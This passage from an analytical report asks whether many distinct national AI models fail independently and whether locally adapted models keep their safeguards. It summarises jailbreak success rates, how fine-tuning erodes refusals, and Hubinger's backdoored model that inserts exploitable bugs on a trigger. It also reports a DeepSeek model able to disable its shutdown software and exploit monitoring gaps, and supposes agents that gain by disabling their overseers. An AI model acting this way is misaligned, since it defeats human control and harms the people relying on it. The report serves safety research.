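Their main measure, the opinion stability index, combines how much an agent's comment differs from what came before in meaning (weighted 0.4), complexity (0.3), and emotional tone (0.3). The researchers counted a sharp fall in the index as a change of opinion. They attributed the change to a provocateur if it followed shifts in the provocateur's own comments, or if the agent's comment was close to the provocateur's in both time and meaning.

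The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments on a topic formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed theirs more often, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as evidence that open models make a more resilient ecosystem.

The comparison is not a fair test of openness, because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the proprietary models faced one human. According to the supplement, this difference probably explains some of the extra variety. The labels are also doubtful, because the proprietary group included Llama, an open-weight model that was the easiest in the group to influence. ChatGPT rated how risky each comment was, and only the researchers checked the measures.

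A more basic problem is that a model that is easy to influence is not necessarily safe. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a summary from the senior author's university, explains that the commercial models resisted harmful positions but that this rigidity would also make them harder to correct. The debates tested whether provocateurs could push models towards extreme views, but not whether others could correct a model that started out dangerous. The clearest finding is that provocateurs acting on instructions could sway the open models, which would worry most safety researchers.

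#### Does joint harm fall exponentially?

The supplement states that the probability of all agents behaving harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows, provided their objectives are "orthogonal", or unrelated. An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), describes the agents as independent and refers to all of them turning harmful at once. The middle column of the table above shows this case, with the probability falling from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. The debates compared two groups of models and did not measure how joint harm changes with the number of agents.

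The claim covers only catastrophes that require every agent to fail. On the same assumptions, the probability that at least one agent turns harmful rises towards certainty as agents are added, reaching 88 per cent with 20 agents that each have a 10 per cent chance. Omitting this probability is more serious because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves write that the primary risk from AI is misuse by people, and a malicious user needs only one agent that will help.

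Unrelated objectives also don't guarantee independent failures. An agent that maximises a company's profit and one that maximises the area of a forest might both gain by disabling the people who could switch them off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents with different instructions may also run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two economists at the US Federal Reserve (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), shows that when agents share a model, adding more of them can't reduce their joint risk below a certain minimum. Suppose that each of five agents has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that 2 percentage points of this come from a flaw in the model they share. The probability that all five fail is then slightly above 0.02, about 2,000 times higher than if they were independent. With a thousand agents, it would still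 be about 0.02. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring the agents can't lower this minimum, and that the only way to do so is to limit dependence on the shared model in advance.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that adding a second system doesn't make the first more dangerous. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives reasons to doubt this, using guards at nuclear sites as an example. Extra guards can introduce errors that defeat the whole force, each guard may work less hard because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008), by Navid Ghaffarzadegan, supported two of these ideas. But Bunn replies in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, since adding more might still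 help substantially.

Developers who compete may cut corners. Suppose a rival's arrival raises each system's chance of failure from 10 to 15 per cent, and the two systems fail independently. The chance that every system fails still falls, from 10 to 2.25 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 10 to about 28 per cent. For the second system to reduce expected harm, a catastrophe that requires every system to fail would have to be more than about 2.3 times as harmful as one that a single failure can cause. Without the cut corners, it would only have to be more harmful.

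The model also leaves out conflict between systems. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology textbook about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above, so both prices rose with every round. Each program did what its owner designed it to do. Two military systems could escalate a crisis in the same way, a danger that doesn't exist with only one system. The danger may also grow faster than the number of systems, because two systems form one pair, five form ten pairs, and ten form 45.

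Plurality could reduce risk by letting developers learn from each other's accidents. If one system has a small accident, the developers of the others can fix the same fault before it causes a large one. This requires developers to disclose their accidents, which secret national projects may not do. The differences that stop systems from failing together also make one system's accidents less informative about the others. Some catastrophes also come without warning. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people tend to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes because they have no experience of them.

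The other omission is containment, where a working system limits the damage from a failing one. It can matter more than any other number in the model. In the earlier example, where the second system was less safe than the first, an all-fail catastrophe had to be more than 2.25 times as harmful as a one-fail catastrophe for the second system to help. If the working system could stop half of the other's failures, that figure would fall to 0.625. If it could stop 70 per cent, adding the second system would reduce both kinds of risk. For a fast-spreading pathogen, though, the proportion it could stop might be close to zero.

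## Whether different AI systems fail independently

An AI system can outvote or contain a failing one only if it doesn't fail at the same time. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, mostly with exam questions and short programs. Few of them set out to study culture, so applying most of their findings to culturally distinct systems involves some guesswork.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

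People usually worry that something unexpected will make a monoculture's shared system fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. A separate evaluator would have ranked the remaining candidates independently.

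Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which an order is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts the wrong way round. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method the other firm uses. But if both use it, neither hires the best candidate 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent if both use their own evaluators. The two hires are also worth slightly less in total.

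The loss here is small and disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The result still shows that independent errors are valuable, because a slightly worse system can improve a group's decisions if it makes different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

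*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choices.

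Two systems agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is only weak evidence of a link between them, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia guess Sydney, and they can do so independently. Some matches are harder to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

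On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 points, a shared architecture by 8, and the same increase in accuracy by 5. On both leaderboards, accurate models tended to share errors even if different companies had made them.

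Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that architectures like Mamba, which Falcon H1 Arabic partly uses, may not be enough to make models err differently.

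Similar mistakes across models are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

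Shared judgements can also lead every firm to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of that gap is legitimate, because good recruiters would also agree about who was unqualified. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 evaluation of 50 models on six prediction tasks, found that the models were similar but that exclusion by every model was rare. Rewording the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

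### Whether models give the same answers to open questions

Gradual value lock-in depends on whether models lead people towards the same ideas, and exam results reveal little about that. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They took this and similar results as signs of a "hivemind" that could narrow human creativity.

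Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the models also made many less common comparisons, including pickpockets and glaciers. The weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent of the new answers and only 3.3 per cent of a set that Jiang's team supplied, so it was not really a second cluster. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

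Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have much less in common. As a baseline, they instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs were similar enough to pass Jiang's threshold for convergence. Pairs from the original work still passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also have given similar answers.

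Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Users can therefore get alternatives from existing models by asking for them, but those who accept the first answer will mostly get the same one as one another.

### A measure that predicts shared errors

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether two models' ordinary writing can predict how often they make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared all 703 pairs.

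They measured difference by compressing the answers. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of the two texts, and C(xy) the compressed length of both joined together. The normalised compression distance is then:

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

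If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the joined text to 130, the distance is 0.3. If the joined text compresses to 200 bytes, the program has detected no overlap between the texts and the distance is 1.

This distance partly reflects which characters a model uses. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict. The remaining part depended on the order of the characters, and so on features such as phrasing and structure. The result depended on this adjustment. Without it, pairs with a larger distance shared slightly more errors, not fewer.

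The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks that had not been used to measure the distances. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this for how strongly the other 36 models tended toward the wrong answers to each question. This deals with the Sydney problem, because a mistake that nearly every model makes no longer counts as evidence of a special link between two of them.

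Pairs that differed more in their writing shared fewer errors, even after Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared error was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that shared error always falls as difference rises. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six of them the interval included zero. Excess shared error, measured on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, fell by 48 per cent, from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different.

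Models that actually worked differently were less likely to fail together, which is good evidence for diversity, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in rank, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

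Differences in meaning did not reduce shared error in the same way. Excess shared error was 0.141 among pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart. The prompts were not about moral or political values, so the result does not rule out a benefit from cultural difference. But it suggests that two models can give noticeably different answers in conversation and still fail on the same problems.

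The results also help explain why a difference in provider is a poor proxy for diversity. Pairs of models varied widely in how many errors they shared, and you can't tell where a pair falls in that range from the companies' names. Tieman and Markou did not test whether provider predicts shared errors, but they cite Kim and Goel's findings that models from different companies often share errors. A government that buys models from two companies therefore can't tell how independently the models fail until someone compares them.

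### Coding agents repeat an old experiment

Engineers studied whether separately written programs fail independently long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program to the same specification, without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

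In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI write programs for the same task, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

One geometrical mistake caused most of the failures. The task included checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from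 the same agent.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48. The worst groups still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their members had made the same mistake, which a majority vote cannot correct.

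Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Combining five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing models was therefore worthwhile, but it helped far less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

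Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Kim and Goel found the opposite trend. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, because Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests, whereas Kim and Goel compared answers to multiple-choice questions. It is too early to conclude that better models always fail more alike.

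Failures overlapped more on edge cases, meaning unusual inputs such as the largest number a program must handle. The average overlap was 3.39 standard deviations above what independent failures would produce, compared with 2.04 for ordinary inputs. Part of this difference may arise because there were more edge-case tests. But if systems fail together more often in unusual conditions, their record on ordinary tasks will make them look more independent than they would be in a crisis.

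### The shared ancestry of national models

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces shared errors to what two systems have in common, including their training data, base model and safety training. Systems from different companies usually have different safety training and perhaps different base models, but much of their training data is likely to be the same because developers draw on the same public web.

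Many national models also share a base. Two projects picked at random from the 25 in CNAS's index that disclose a base would have a 30 per cent chance of both using Llama. Working in different languages does not alone make Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and another country's Llama model independent systems.

Closely related models can make very similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which could also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both missed. Long training in Thai or Indonesian might make two models differ more than adding vision did, but a test in English wouldn't show how much.

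A shared base model could also pass on a hidden fault to the systems built on it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into software when it saw a certain trigger. The behaviour survived later safety training, so local fine-tuning might not remove such a fault either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the broader problem that agents with similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

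South Korea and Switzerland trained A.X K1 and Apertus from scratch, without inheriting weights from other models, but such models can still inherit errors from shared data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and all nine models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem also cites evidence that attackers can poison web data at modest cost. Poisoned pages could reach both the Korean and Swiss models even if they shared no weights. Training on national archives that other developers don't have would reduce the overlap, but only to the extent that the archives replaced shared data.

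Training on another model's outputs also links AI systems, and these links can cross borders in both directions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Llama, an American model, that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. Calling the result either American or Chinese leaves out part of its origin. Developers can also train on other models' outputs by accident, as more of the text on the web comes from AI.

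Variety among models may limit the damage from training on model-generated text, which can lead to model collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. After training, the copies generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. They judged each group by how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text.

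A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but over ten rounds four models did best on average. The ideal number kept rising when Hodel and West extended the experiment to twenty rounds. Larger models and more data increased the advantage of variety. These results support having many models as a safeguard against a slow loss of knowledge, but they are weak evidence about sudden disasters. The models also differed only because each received a random share of the text, and the largest had 350 million parameters, about one eight-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

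### Whether American and Chinese models make different mistakes

The most direct comparison comes from *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang. In one task, three American and three Chinese models had to choose the English equivalent of a Chinese expression. The American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) most often erred by choosing an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were more likely to choose a literal translation, as was GLM when the instructions were in English. Literal translations made up a smaller share of the errors overall when the instructions were in Chinese, so the pattern depended partly on the language of the instructions.

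American and Chinese models can therefore go wrong in different ways. But the comparison covers the kinds of wrong answer each model chose, not how often two models missed the same question. If an American model chose the wrong tone and a Chinese model translated literally, both would still fail. Their disagreement could at least warn a user that something was wrong, which two identical mistakes would not.

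*RegioZH* (2026) shows that a national label can also be too broad. It tests models on regional varieties of Chinese, including those used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. SeaLLMs, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, made more mistakes than Qwen and GLM, and 67 per cent of its mistakes involved regional terms. Qwen and GLM made fewer mistakes with these terms, but a larger share of their errors concerned local customs and institutions. One question, for example, required an understanding of how public and private hospitals differ in Hong Kong, which a model from mainland China may lack just as an American one may.

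In programming, models' countries of origin did not reliably predict whether they failed independently. One of the most correlated pairs in Nogueira and colleagues' results was Claude 3 Haiku, from the American company Anthropic, and a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The least correlated pair came from two American companies, OpenAI and Google. Two pairs can't establish a general rule, and differences in capability may explain both results. Ron and colleagues also included Chinese Qwen models but did not compare results by country. Tieman and Markou's 38 models include American, Chinese and French ones, so a researcher with their data could sort the 703 pairs by country to see whether models from the same country fail together more often.

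Models from different societies are perhaps most likely to fail independently where judgement depends on social knowledge, such as in recognising that an official's order is illegal. Local training can teach a model how a Hong Kong hospital works, but the circle mistake is wrong in every culture. Models have less reason to differ in their understanding of computer networks or pathogens.

### A test that would settle the matter

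Benchmark errors are only an indirect guide to catastrophic failures. A wrong answer usually shows that a model lacks some knowledge or skill, whereas a catastrophe could come from a very capable model that pursues the wrong goal or helps the wrong person. Two models that miss the same physics questions might have had different safety training and refuse different requests. In that case, they would fail together in dangerous situations less often than their benchmark errors suggest.

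Benchmarks could also understate how often different models fail together. An attacker who finds a trick that works on one model can try it on every other, whereas exam questions don't adapt to the models that answer them. Models that seem fairly independent on ordinary questions might fail together because someone has searched for a weakness they share.

A better test would separate the effect of culture from the effect of the base model. Researchers could take one American and one Chinese base model of similar ability and adapt each for both Indonesia and Switzerland, using the same methods and amount of safety training. Comparing the Indonesian and Swiss versions of the same base model would show how much independence cultural adaptation adds. Comparing the two Indonesian versions would show how much comes from using a different base model.

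The researchers would then put all four models through the same simulated emergencies. A model might face a disguised request for help with a weapon, a chance to switch off its own monitoring, or an order to help a leader ignore an election result. The researchers would have to judge every model by the same definition of failure, since otherwise a cultural disagreement about what counts as harm could look like independence. They would also need to run each scenario several times, because a model may fail only some of the time.

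The main result would be the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two models each failed in 10 per cent of 10,000 scenarios, independence would imply about 100 joint failures, and 500 joint failures would give a ratio of 5. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for a model that checks another's work, which is the rate at which the checker misses the other model's flaws divided by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. For both ratios, 1 indicates independence, and a value below 1 means the systems tend to cover each other's weaknesses.

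Some scenarios will be hard for every model, so even unrelated models may have a ratio above 1. Comparing pairs of models is therefore more informative than any single ratio. If the Indonesian and Swiss versions of one base failed together almost as often as two copies of the same model, cultural adaptation would add little protection. If their ratio was much closer to 1, a country could gain real independence without paying for its own pretraining. If only changing the base made a difference, governments that wanted independence would need to train their own models or choose a base that their neighbours don't use.

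Rare failures would be the hardest to study. If each model fails once in 1,000 scenarios and failures are independent, two models will fail together once in a million, and researchers would need many millions of runs to measure the ratio well. They could use scenarios that cause failures more often, but would then have to assume the same pattern holds for rarer failures. They should also let attackers develop tricks against one model and try them on the other three, since random scenarios would miss weaknesses that an attacker could find.

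## Whether locally adapted models keep their safeguards

Critics of national AI projects expect local models to fail more often than foreign ones, because small teams can do less safety work and adapting a foreign model may undo the original developer's safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from sending models harmful requests and counting how many they answer.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

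A team adapting a model for Thailand might fine-tune it on thousands of Thai questions and answers about cooking, tax or school exams. If few of the answers are refusals, the training pushes the model towards answering whatever people ask.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doing it has good intentions. Harmful examples did the most damage, but ordinary, widely used data sets also made models less safe.

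Researchers have since proposed several reasons, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change to the opening can bypass it. It also relies on a small share of the model's parameters, which further training can easily disturb. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so fine-tuning tends to pull models back towards their behaviour before safety training.

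The choice of training examples also affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. Training on them weakened the model's safety. Someone reading the data would be unlikely to notice the problem, since each example looks innocent.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever culture the training data comes from. Training on recipes from Texas could weaken them as much as training on recipes from Thailand. So if a Thai model refuses less than the original, that doesn't show that Thai language or values caused the change.

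Teams can limit the loss of safeguards by including refusals in their own training data. They can also merge the adapted model with the original by combining their weights. *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adapting models to languages with little digital text, found that merging helped preserve how the original handled bias and toxic language in English. It warns that merging alone probably won't make a model safe in other languages.

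### The Seoul study of sovereign models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models for local knowledge and safety in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. Eight were national models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden, and two were American models included for comparison, GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. The culture tests were in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian.

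The safety test used ten harmful requests on topics such as crime, hate speech and self-harm. It combined each request with each of 75 ready-made texts designed to get round safeguards, which gave 750 outputs per model. It covered nine models, leaving out GPT-4o and South Korea's HyperClovaX and adding a larger Llama model.

| Model | Developer's country | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
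| Llama3-70B | United States | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | United States | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | France | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | France | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time against Llama3-8B, compared with 32.2 to 73.6 per cent against models from companies with a large domestic presence but limited global reach. That description hardly fits Alibaba, whose Qwen2-7B had the lowest rate in the range. They also say that attacks on the Thai and Nordic models, which both derive from Llama3-8B, succeeded two to three times as often as attacks on the original, but their detailed figures give about 2.2 times for the Thai model and 4.5 times for the Nordic one. When nobody tried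 to get round the models' safeguards, the Nordic model gave harmful answers to five of the ten requests and Llama3-8B gave none.

The two derivatives are the best evidence that local adaptation makes models less safe, but the cause is unclear. Fine-tuning may have weakened the refusals Meta trained into its model, or the teams may have started from the raw base model, which has few refusals, and added too few of their own. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either derivative. The cause matters to other teams because protecting Meta's refusals during training only helps if the starting model has them.

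Model size explains little of the difference in vulnerability. The two Llama models were about equally hard to attack, while the larger Qwen2 model was nearly twice as vulnerable as the smaller one. Differences in the developers' safety training probably mattered more.

The local models carried extra risk and also scored lower than GPT-4o on local knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, GPT-4o scored 88 per cent in Korean, against 72 for HyperClovaX. It scored 73 per cent in Thai, against 46 for Typhoon, and 95 in Norwegian, against 61 for the Nordic model. Typhoon and the Nordic model, both derived from Llama3-8B, also scored slightly below the unadapted version, which got 47 in Thai and 62 in Norwegian.

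Some local models did better than American ones. Qwen2-72B outscored GPT-4o on the Chinese questions. Native Thai speakers rated Typhoon's answers 3 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 1 for Llama3-8B's, and native Korean speakers thought HyperClovaX's stories fitted Korean culture slightly better than GPT-4o's. But only 15 people gave these ratings across all six languages.

The safety results are also limited. Chae and colleagues used one method of attack and 750 variations on ten requests, which are much less informative than 750 separate requests. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Seo (2026) reports in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지* that South Korea's four leading national models had between 250 billion and 750 billion parameters in July 2026. The largest, K-Exaone 2.0, is nearly a hundred times the size of the Exaone model in the Seoul study.

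### Government tests of newer models

In December 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao, had scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The foreign models dated from 2024, and the ministry had an interest in a good result for a Korean product. Still, a domestic developer can evidently match the safeguards of well-known foreign models, so national models are not necessarily less safe.

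The public knows much less about the other Korean models. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, but none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The institute had published results only for Kanana.

Meanwhile the government was running a contest to choose which national models to keep supporting. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25, according to Seo's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026). The main benchmark, worth 25 points, combined nine tests of abilities such as coding, reasoning and using tools. Experts and users might take safety into account, but the published breakdown has no separate score for it.

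The most detailed tests of Chinese models come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused when CAISI, without stating a malicious purpose, gave it ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

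CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its website. This is the right comparison for judging which model is easier to misuse, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from safety training.

In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting attacks. A Chinese AI safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). These faults are more relevant to loss of control than to misuse.

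Outsiders often have to run such tests because developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies had published results by the launch date for only nine of those 31. They may have tested more models privately.

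### Money, priorities and culture

Weak safeguards in a national model could come from a shortage of money, the developer's priorities, or the cultural adaptation itself. The Chinese results suggest that a shortage of money is not the whole explanation, since Z.ai had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026 and Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China. Neither company was adapting a Western model, a process that can damage the model's refusals.

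Priorities seem to matter more. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Chinese developers can evidently make a model avoid subjects when they have a strong reason to. If Kimi K3's developer had cared as much about preventing cyberattacks, the British and American testers would probably have met more resistance.

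A model can follow local political rules closely and still have weak protection against dangerous requests. A government that judges a national model by whether it respects local taboos might miss that weakness.

Teaching a model to refuse requests for insults or help with fraud costs little compared with pretraining, but finding out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon takes experts whom small countries may not have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that testers in each language need native fluency as well as knowledge of the weapons concerned. Export controls may also restrict who can see the test questions. A Thai team could therefore handle ordinary safety well but have no reliable way to check for the worst dangers.

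To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of a model on local data and another on the same amount of ordinary English data, and give both the same safety training. A recent African study comes fairly close to this, and not all of its results count against local adaptation.

### Where global models are weaker

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in a language with less training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data, but only 43.9 per cent in languages with little. A joint test by several governments' safety institutes also found weaker protection outside English.

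Weak safeguards in one language affect people everywhere, because an attacker can choose which language to use. If a global company neglects safeguards in Yoruba, someone in London could exploit the gap with a translation program.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Wolof. They used the American model Grok 3 to write situations specific to each country, each with two safe and two unsafe requests, so that the context stayed the same while the user's intention changed. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations, which gave about 2,000 requests per language.

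GPT-5.6 Sol then judged how well a selection of models handled the requests. These are some of its scores for safety, out of 100.

| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The most useful comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and its African adaptation, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B. The adapted model scored almost 15 points higher on safety in African languages but 8 points lower in English. Adaptation can therefore make a model safer for its intended users but less safe in another language. This is only one pair of models, and an AI judge scored them.

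GPT-5.6 Luna did far better than any African-adapted model, even in African languages. By this measure, a Hausa speaker who wants a safe assistant should choose GPT-5.6 Luna, an American model. A strong general model with thorough safety training can evidently outperform a small local model in the languages the local model was adapted for.

Azime and colleagues also noticed that weak models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make these models look safer than they are. Language training can also add to the danger, because clear harmful answers may replace the garbled ones if a team improves a model's Yoruba without teaching it to refuse in Yoruba.

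### How local teams have repaired the gap

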